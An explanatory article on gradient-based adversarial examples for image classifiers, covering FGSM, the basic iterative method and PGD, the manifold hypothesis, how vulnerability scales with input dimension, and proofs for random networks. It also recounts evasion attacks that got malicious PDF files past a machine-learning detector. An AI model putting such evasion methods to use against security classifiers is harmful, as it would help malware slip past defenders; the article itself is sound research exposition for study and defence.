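# Gradient-based adversarial examples: why small first-order steps cross decision boundaries and leave the data distribution

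## Adversarial examples and the puzzle they pose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier's output changes although the correct answer does not. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe a photo of a pig that a network labels an airliner after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to see. Similar attacks work on classifiers of speech, video, text and malware. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still describes defence against them as a challenge that needs more research.

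The best-known methods for finding adversarial examples compute the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error changes with each input value, and move the input a short way in a direction that increases the error. According to one common explanation, a small step is enough because natural inputs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, the step leaves that part, and training has done almost nothing to make the classifier accurate outside it.

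### Classifiers, gradients and boundaries

A greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The image is therefore a list of 784 numbers, or a point $x$ in 784-dimensional space. A classifier is a function that turns those numbers into ten scores, one per digit, and outputs the digit with the highest score. In a neural network, this function has many adjustable weights, written $\theta$.

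The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that is small when the network scores the correct label $y$ well above the others and large when it does not. Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, keeping the images fixed, and nudges the weights so that the loss falls. An attack swaps the roles. As Mądry and colleagues set it out, training looks for

$$\min_\theta L(\theta, x, y),$$

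over many labelled images, whereas an attacker freezes the weights and looks for

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, the difference between the attacked image and the original, and $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations small enough to count. The vector of derivatives that guides this search is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$. For an MNIST digit it has 784 entries, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel brightens. A first-order attack uses only function values and input gradients. It may take many steps or, like the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), just one.

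Whether a perturbation is "small enough" depends on how its size is measured. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brightening every pixel of a digit by 0.1 gives an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.1 and an $L_2$ norm of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. Turning one black pixel fully white gives 1 on both, so it is the smaller change in $L_2$ but the larger one in $L_\infty$. Neither norm measures what people notice. An attack's perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest perturbation it may use, measured in the chosen norm.

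The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. For typical two-class networks with smooth activation functions, *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes it as a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, and an adversarial example as a nearby point on the other side. Crossing the boundary is a mistake only if the correct answer stays the same, since a 3 that someone has redrawn as an 8 should change class. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) therefore locates adversarial examples in the volume between the model's boundary and a perfect classifier's.

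### The data and the space around them

Setting the 784 pixels to random brightnesses produces static, and one could repeat this for a very long time without producing a digit. The data distribution, the probability distribution that natural inputs come from, puts nearly all its probability on a tiny part of the space. Within that part, each image has many close variants. A handwritten 7, for example, can lean a little further or have a thicker stroke and still be a 7. These observations motivate the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface called the data manifold. Slanting the 7 moves it along the manifold (on-manifold), while adding faint static moves it away (off-manifold).

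Codimension is the number of input dimensions minus the dimension of the manifold. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) uses the familiar cases of a curve, which has dimension 1, and a surface, which has dimension 2; in ordinary three-dimensional space their codimensions are 2 and 1. For images the figure is far larger. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the dimension of several image collections from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. The idea is that doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by $2^d$ on a manifold of dimension $d$. Their estimates vary with the number of neighbours that enter the calculation:

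| Image collection | Input dimensions | Estimated manifold dimension | Implied codimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 771–777 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 | 3,046–3,059 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 | 150,485–150,502 |

To check the method, Pope and colleagues applied it to dog pictures from an image generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten. Still, estimates vary too much for the exact figures to be reliable. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) collects MNIST estimates as low as 5, and when *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on images of the digit 1 alone, seven gave values between about 8 and 15 and one gave 85. The manifold hypothesis is also controversial. But the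 geometric account needs only a large codimension, and even an estimate of 85 would leave about 700 directions that lead off the data.

### Two discoveries in 2013

People were fooling simple classifiers well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the work back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. Some researchers hoped nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 one group attacked its own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and only 0.025% of the malicious files got past it. But that attack was suited to linear models, and Biggio and Roli recall asking what would happen if the attacker designed one for nonlinear models. The gradient of the classifier's score was the obvious tool, because it shows which features to change.

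Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, turned this into an algorithm. Let $g(x)$ be a score that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input $x^0$, the attacker solves

$$\min_x g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

by taking small steps down the gradient of $g$ and returning to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step goes too far. The demonstration on MNIST used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can, to tell 3s from 7s. With a budget of about 2.5% of the total possible change in brightness, the attack made the machine read a 3 as a 7, and the altered image looked only faintly like a 7.

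The PDF test was closer to real use. The detector counted about 100 keywords in each file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. An attacker with no access to the detector's internals did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the detector, then attacking the substitute.

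Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the same phenomenon from another side and gave it its name. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to see what deep networks had learned, and expected that changing a network's answer would take visible changes to the object or its background. They looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label $l$:

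$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output, $r$ the perturbation and $m$ the number of pixel values; the last condition keeps the result a valid image. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they used a standard gradient-based optimiser (L-BFGS) to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label $l$, and searched for a weighting at which the network's label changed to $l$. They found an adversarial example for every sample they tried, in every network. For AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel (as a root mean square), less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The network labelled all the altered pictures in their published figure "ostrich".

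Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that alters the classification, which puts the example just across the decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues instead limited the size of the change and moved the classifier's score as far as possible within that limit, because a defender can catch an example that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly.

The difference shows up in transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Minimal perturbations made for one network caused the other to misread 5.9% of the test digits, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they scaled the perturbations up from an average of 0.062 per pixel to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for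 noise. An example that has only just crossed one network's boundary may well fall short of the other's, but a larger step in the same direction often crosses both, even though the networks had no training images in common.

### Right almost everywhere, wrong close by

Those networks misread about 2% of unaltered test digits. They misread all of them after perturbations of around 0.06 per pixel, made separately for each network. The $L_2$ distance is about 1.7, roughly the same as turning three black pixels white. The puzzle is how a classifier can be right on nearly every natural input and wrong so close to each one.

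A model can have high test accuracy and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, because test accuracy is an average over the data distribution and puts no limit on errors at inputs that the distribution almost never produces. As Mądry and colleagues stress, training also minimises the average loss on natural examples, without accounting for the worst case nearby. This explains why such errors can exist without showing up in a test, but not why they lie so close to every image.

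Adversarial errors are hard to produce by accident. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training digits, which changed the images more than their adversarial perturbations did, and two of their networks with hidden layers made no mistakes. When the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, about half the answers were still correct.

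"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggests that adversarial inputs have such low probability that a test set rarely or never contains one, yet are dense, "much like the rational numbers". There is a fraction between any two real numbers, but a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a fraction. Similarly, there could be an adversarial input near every image, with almost no chance of finding one at random. This was a guess, and the paper acknowledges no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

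The analogy with the rational numbers fails if taken literally, because a network's scores vary continuously with its input. If a wrong class wins by some margin at one point, it also wins throughout a small ball around that point, and that ball has positive volume, whereas the set of rationals has zero volume. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) also rejected a looser version of the analogy, in which tiny pockets of error are scattered everywhere. When they moved an image of a digit along a single well-chosen line, the errors filled long unbroken stretches of it. Scattered pockets would also make it hard to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separately trained networks would be unlikely to have pockets in the same places. Goodfellow et al. did keep the link with improbable inputs, arguing that classifiers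 work on naturally occurring data but fail at points with low probability under the data distribution.

### Three claims in one account

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, turned that link into a geometric argument. A learned boundary can classify every point on a low-dimensional data manifold correctly and still get many points near it wrong, and the higher the codimension, the more directions there are in which to leave. Put together with gradient attacks, the account makes three claims:

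- A short step along the input gradient is enough to carry a natural input across the decision boundary.
- The step takes the input off the data manifold, into a region where natural data almost never occur.
- The classifier errs because the input has left the data.

People often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a short gradient step crosses the decision boundary, that it leaves the data distribution, and that it crosses the boundary because it leaves the distribution. Anyone with the model can test the first by running the attack, without reference to the data manifold. The second depends on the data distribution, which nobody knows exactly for photographs or speech. The third is harder still to establish, since it could be false even if every successful attack ended far from the data.

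Distance from the data manifold is not sufficient to cause an error, so the direction of a perturbation must matter too. If the MNIST manifold has at most 13 dimensions and is roughly flat at this scale, then on average less than 2% of a random perturbation's squared length lies along it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an $L_2$ length of about 2.8, so it moves a digit further off the manifold than an adversarial perturbation of length 1.7 could, yet the networks still classified the noisy digits well.

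Biggio and colleagues saw low-density regions as a hazard for the attacker, because training hardly constrains the score where there are no data, and a descent that ends there may not produce an error. They added a term to the attack that pulled it towards known legitimate files. With this term, linear detectors were harder to fool within a given number of changes, while neural networks and support vector machines with curved boundaries were easier to fool. The neural-network result is weaker evidence about density than it seems, because the score was so flat around many malicious files that the attack without the term could not get started.

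A different objection is that some errors lie on the manifold. A 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites it as proof that leaving the manifold can't be the full explanation. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites the same study for the finding that adversarial examples are off-manifold, with the on-manifold ones counted as ordinary generalisation errors. The two readings are compatible, because the usual attacks may well leave the manifold even though a search confined to it also finds errors.

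## Why one gradient step can change the classification

A perturbation too faint to notice can change a classification because an image has thousands of values and the gradient gives which way to nudge each one. Each nudge raises the loss only slightly, but the increases add up.

### From the gradient to the fast gradient sign method

Close to an image $x$, a smooth loss is approximately linear. Its first-order Taylor expansion is

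$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L,$$

where $g \cdot \delta$ multiplies the change in each value by the matching gradient entry and sums the products. If the approximation holds, the attacker only has to make $g \cdot \delta$ as large as possible within the budget $\varepsilon$, and that problem has an exact solution.

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, every value may move by up to $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. So the best perturbation moves each of them by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where the gradient entry is positive and downwards where it is negative:

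$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1.$$

Under an $L_2$ budget the values share a fixed total length, and the attacker does best to spend it in proportion to the gradient entries:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \|g\|_2.$$

Either way, the largest increase is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient $g$, which is the largest value of $g \cdot \delta$ over all $\delta$ of size at most 1, measured in the norm that limits the perturbation. The dual of $L_\infty$ is $L_1$, the sum of the absolute values, and $L_2$ is its own dual. In general, an $L_p$ limit on the perturbation goes with the $L_q$ norm of the gradient, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$ (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*).

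The $L_\infty$ step is FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It needs one gradient, which backpropagation computes efficiently, as it does during training. Because FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient's components, it changes a pixel that barely affects the loss by as much as it changes the most influential one.

Suppose a classifier computes a linear score $w \cdot x$ from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and every weight is either $+1/\sqrt{3072}$ or $-1/\sqrt{3072}$, about 0.018 in size. Take $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight brightness steps. Moving one value by that much changes the score by less than 0.0006. If the attacker picks every sign to match the weights, the 3,072 contributions all point the same way and the score changes by

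$$3072 \times \frac{8}{255} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{3072}} = \frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the change has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.03. Both perturbations change every value by the same amount and have the same length in every norm. The difference in direction alone makes the effect 55 times as large. Networks that tolerate considerable random noise can therefore fail after a much smaller change in the right direction.

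### The first experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on four kinds of classifier, including softmax regression, logistic regression and maxout networks. Softmax regression is a linear classifier with one score per class, and logistic regression is its two-class version. A maxout network is a neural network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Classifier | Data | $\varepsilon$ | Error after FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
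|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered digits. FGSM is exact for this model because the score is linear and the loss always increases as the score gets worse, so the sign step is the most damaging perturbation within the budget.

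These budgets are fairly large. On MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ is a quarter of the full brightness range, and a step of that size has an $L_2$ length of up to 7, about four times that of the minimal perturbations Szegedy and colleagues found. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, so people still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 and does not convert directly into brightness steps. In a more striking demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the size of a single brightness step, was enough to change the label of a photo.

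Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. People had previously blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Engineers choose nearly linear components because they make training easier. The most common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a network behaves almost linearly around an image, the arithmetic of the worked example also applies to the network.

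"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports three further pieces of evidence for the linear explanation. First, when a digit is moved along the FGSM direction, the plotted curves of a maxout network's ten class scores are visibly made of straight pieces. Second, when softmax regression and the maxout network both misclassified an adversarial example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near learned prototypes, the figure was 54.3%. This suggests that the maxout network had learned something close to the linear classifier for the task, which would also help explain transfer. Third, the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the digits after FGSM, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

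Training on random noise gave little protection against FGSM examples. A maxout network trained on digits with a random $+0.25$ or $-0.25$ added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of them, whereas training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%. Random perturbations almost never point along the gradient, so a network can train on many of them without encountering one that greatly increases its loss.

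### Does the effect grow with dimension?

The linear explanation implies that larger images should be easier to attack. If a score has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the sign step changes it by $\varepsilon m n$. This change grows in proportion to $n$, while the $L_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found this unconvincing, because the score of the clean image is also a sum over $n$ inputs. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, $w \cdot x$ grows in proportion to $n$ as well, and the ratio between the attack's effect and the original score stays put. In the worked example, a change of 1.74 matters only if the clean score was smaller than that. For a linear score with offset $b$, the smallest $L_\infty$ perturbation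 that reaches the boundary has size

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1},$$

and extra pixels make the classifier more vulnerable only if they increase the denominator faster than the numerator.

One experiment tested whether images with more pixels are easier to attack. It enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by about 51, and added slight noise to both versions. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at either size. Making it misread 99% of the test digits took an $L_2$ perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. These are root-mean-square changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the large digits were hardly easier to attack. The altered digits looked about equally distorted at both sizes.

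Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class puts nearly all its weight on the right half. Moving an image along the gradient to the boundary turns its right half grey, and moving it further produces a genuine member of the other class. So a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs need not have adversarial examples. They argue that the boundary must also lie close to the data for such examples to exist.

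The objection works because a trained linear classifier's weights line up with the difference between the classes. On MNIST, the weights look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, so the pixels of a clean digit mostly push the score in a consistent direction, as the attack does. With random weights, the contributions of a clean image's pixels largely cancel, and only the attack's contributions add up.

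Random weights are where every network's training starts. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that Goodfellow and colleagues had treated the typical weight size $m$ as fixed, whereas standard initialisation makes it shrink as a neuron gets more inputs. Take a single neuron connected to all $d$ inputs. Its weights start with a variance of about $1/d$, so a typical weight is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. An $L_\infty$ attack then changes the output by about

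$$\varepsilon \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

The effect grows with $\sqrt{d}$, not $d$. Doubling both the height and the width of an image quadruples $d$ and doubles the effect, so the 1.74 in the worked example would become 3.48. The scaling also holds for other $L_p$ attacks if the budget grows with $d^{1/p}$, which keeps the typical change per pixel constant.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same scaling for deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional (a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image). They assume that:

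- the weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated;
- each ReLU switches off half of its inputs, independently of the weights;
- the neurons form layers, and no path passes through the same layer twice.

The variance rule keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. It also compensates exactly for the number of paths through the network, which is why the result does not depend on the architecture. Starting with smaller weights would not help, because the signal would fade in a deep network and training would fail. The proof does not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections break the variance rule. Average pooling, which replaces groups of neighbouring values with their mean, reduces the gradients.

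Training breaks these assumptions, so the scaling has to be tested on trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size. Accuracy stayed the same across sizes, but the average $L_1$ norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability grew with it. Sufficiently strong adversarial training removed this dependence on $d$, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

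Like enlarging the digits, copying pixels adds no information, but it made only the convolutional networks more vulnerable, not the support vector machine. This is probably because training a support vector machine favours the smallest weights that separate the classes. If every pixel has four copies, each copy can take a quarter of the old weight, which leaves $\|w\|_1$ unchanged. Nothing comparable in the networks' training favoured spreading out the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and suggest that away from the training data, networks may return towards the gradients they had at initialisation.

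### A proof for random networks

A large gradient guarantees a large change in the loss only if the gradient stays roughly constant along the step. It guarantees a new classification only if the score starts close enough to zero. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that both conditions hold with high probability for a network with random weights. Their network has $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $k$ neurons and a single score, whose sign is the class:

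$$f(x) = \frac{a_1 \psi(w_1 \cdot x) + a_2 \psi(w_2 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k \psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

For neuron $\ell$, the coefficient $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and $w_\ell$ is a random vector whose entries have variance $1/d$, so its length is about 1. The function $\psi$ is the nonlinearity. The input $x$ is any fixed vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The following proof is for smooth $\psi$.

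1. **The score is about 1 in size.** Each $w_\ell \cdot x$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum has $k$ terms of ordinary size with random signs, so it comes to about $\sqrt{k}$, and dividing by $\sqrt{k}$ brings it back to about 1.
2. **The gradient has length about 1.** It is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_\ell a_\ell \, \psi'(w_\ell \cdot x)\, w_\ell$, a sum of $k$ vectors with random signs, and the same cancellation applies.
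3. **The gradient hardly changes nearby.** The matrix of second derivatives has a norm of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. Moving a distance $R$ therefore changes the gradient by at most about $R/\sqrt{d}$, which is negligible as long as $R$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$.
4. **A step of constant length flips the sign.** The score starts at a height of about 1 and slopes down at a rate of about 1 per unit of distance, so a short walk against the slope takes it past zero.

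The input has length $\sqrt{d}$ and the step has length about 1, so the step is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the input. For an input with 3,072 dimensions, that is roughly 2%, ignoring the constants in the theorem. A random step of the same length would typically change the score by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

With ReLUs the third step needs a different argument, because the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues show that the probability that a given neuron switches during a move of length $R$ is at most about $R\sqrt{2\log d / d}$. With 3,072 inputs and a move of length 1, that is about 7% of the neurons, too few to turn the gradient very far. Both the smooth and ReLU versions require the hidden layer's width to grow more slowly than exponentially with $d$, and the ReLU version also requires that layer to be somewhat wider than the input. For ReLUs,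 the single direction $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$ could replace the gradient in the proof for every input.

In simulations with 100 random networks and 100 random inputs per network, a gradient step always flipped the sign when $d$ and $k$ were above 50. The necessary step size stayed roughly constant as $d$ and $k$ grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although the deeper ones needed larger $d$ and $k$ for every step to flip the sign.

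The theorem does not involve a data distribution, so a short gradient step can cross a decision boundary without relying on low-density regions. The success of FGSM is therefore not evidence by itself that the step has left the data. However, the theorem applies to an untrained network, which has not yet learned correct classifications that a step could undo. Training could in principle flatten the slope or move the scores of natural inputs further from zero.

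Later proofs cover more architectures:

- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, with constants that get worse as depth increases. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because a sufficiently deep random network can compute a nearly constant function, which no small perturbation will change.
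- Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much wider range of nonlinearities. They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.
- Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, covered random convolutional networks with a different argument. Rotating the input does not change the statistics of a random first layer, and in high dimensions almost every rotation is close to one that gives the other sign. This proves that a nearby adversarial example exists but supplies no method for finding it, so it does not show that one gradient step is enough.

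### Are trained networks linear enough?

A ReLU network divides its input space into a huge number of small regions. It is exactly linear within each region and changes slope at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every border along a straight line through the input space, and applies it to the line from a test image to its FGSM version. If the network were linear over the whole step, the line would stay inside one region.

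The line from the original image along the FGSM direction crossed many linear regions. On one of the two image collections Sotoudeh and Thakur used (MNIST and CIFAR-10), a normally trained network had a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance along the FGSM direction as along a random one, but for a quarter of the images the ratio was 0.99 or less. A network can have many regions along a line and still be nearly linear there, since the slope might barely change from one region to the next. So they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line. The average relative difference was above 250%, and they concluded that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false.

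This rules out only the simple version of the explanation, in which the gradient at the image describes the network all the way to the adversarial example. The change in score along a line depends only on the component of the gradient that points along it. The rest of the gradient can change a lot without making the step fail, which is why Montanari and Wu's weaker condition is enough. The size of the step matters too. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used perturbations of at most 0.5% of the brightness range on CIFAR-10, and found that the average gradient norm predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly across several training methods. A linear approximation that works at that scale can easily fail over the much longer steps of the early MNIST experiments. Where it fails, an attacker can take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

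Sotoudeh and Thakur also report that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines. The more robust networks were therefore more linear, which is difficult to reconcile with calling vulnerable networks "too linear". This makes sense if linearity and steepness have different effects. A nearly constant gradient makes a single step reliable, but the step can be short only if the gradient is large compared with the gap between the scores. A network whose scores change slowly and at a nearly constant rate around an image is both linear and hard to attack.

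### The same pictures with more pixels

Enlarging digits and copying pixels are artificial ways to test the effect of dimension. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution pictures to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels a side. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes and food in 30 classes, along with AI-generated images classified by which of ten generators made them. For each collection, they trained 64 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training or defence regimes and four resolutions. They measured the mean squared change per input value that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images.

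Larger images needed smaller changes. From 64 to 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed for the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for the image generators. For the seed photographs, the root mean square change fell from about 6.6 to 1.7 brightness steps per value.

By the $\sqrt{d}$ rule, going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies $d$ by 39 and should therefore cut the mean squared change by a factor of 39. Among the undefended networks for food and for image generators, the actual factor ranged from about 7 to about 130. The mean squared change fell in every case, as predicted, but the rule is a poor guide to how much it will fall for any particular network.

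Forcing a particular wrong class required only a somewhat larger change than causing an error of any kind. At 400 pixels, the average target class required two to four times the mean squared change, or up to twice the typical change per value.

The attack in this study took many small steps, so the results show that adversarial examples get closer as resolution rises, but not that a single gradient step will find them. The results also do not isolate dimension as the cause. A larger photograph contains real detail that the smaller one lacks, and a network trained on it may rely on fine patterns that are easy to disturb. The effect was strongest for the image generators, where the telltale differences may well be faint. A larger network input cannot be the whole reason, because one architecture rescaled every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before classifying it, and its adversarial examples also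 got closer at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry and the distribution of real images, or from network design.

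## Iterative attacks and where they stop

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses the whole perturbation budget in a single step in the direction it gives. If the loss surface curves, the gradient partway along that step points in a different direction, and the rest of the step can undo some of the earlier progress. Iterative attacks recompute the gradient after each step, so they succeed on many images where a single step fails. Some iterative attacks stop just past the decision boundary, while others use the whole budget and finish deep inside the wrong class. This difference affects any claim about where adversarial examples lie.

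### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the simplest version, the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image and repeats two operations:

1. Move every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient at the current image.
2. Clip any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, or outside the valid brightness range, back to the nearest permitted value.

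*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* sets the step size $\alpha$ to one brightness step and runs $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\varepsilon)$ iterations, where $\varepsilon$ is the budget in brightness steps. A budget of eight gives ten iterations, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget.

On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, FGSM halved the accuracy of a standard network (Inception v3) even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then hardly changed until the budget $\varepsilon$ reached 32 brightness steps. A longer step along an outdated gradient would produce a plateau like this. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM at every budget below 48.

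Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a closely related method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the point to the nearest permitted one. For an $L_\infty$ budget the projection is the same clipping as before. The new ingredient is a random start: PGD begins at a random point within the budget, and an attacker can run it again from other points and keep the best result. This helps because gradient ascent climbs whichever hill it happens to start on.

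Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, yet their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so the linear approximation there would have predicted a lower loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. This is an extrapolation from experiments, and the loss could have a few isolated higher peaks that gradient methods almost never reach.

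### Two steps by hand

Take a classifier with only two input values, and let $u$ and $v$ be the changes an attacker makes to them. Suppose the correct class leads its rival by a margin of

$$m(u,v) = 0.8 - 2u - v + 4uv.$$

The classifier is right as long as $m$ is positive. The loss rises as $m$ falls, so the attacker tries to lower $m$. The gradient of $m$ is $(-2+4v,\ -1+4u)$, and the term $4uv$ in $m$ supplies the curvature. The budget is 0.5 in the $L_\infty$ norm.

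At the start, the gradient of $m$ is $(-2,-1)$, so FGSM raises both values by 0.5. The linear approximation predicts a margin of $0.8 - 1 - 0.5 = -0.7$. The actual margin is $+0.3$, so the attack fails.

Now run PGD with a step size of 0.4, leaving out the random start so that the two attacks begin at the same point.

1. Both values rise by 0.4, to $(0.4, 0.4)$, where the margin is 0.24.
2. The gradient of $m$ is now $(-0.4, 0.6)$. Its second entry has changed sign, so $u$ should keep rising but $v$ should fall. The step leads to $(0.8, 0)$, which is outside the budget, and the projection brings it back to $(0.5, 0)$. The margin there is $-0.2$, and the classifier is wrong.

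Two more steps take the input to the corner $(0.5, -0.5)$, where the margin is $-0.7$, the lowest value within the budget. PGD had already crossed the boundary at the second step, but it continues because it maximises the loss, which keeps rising beyond the boundary.

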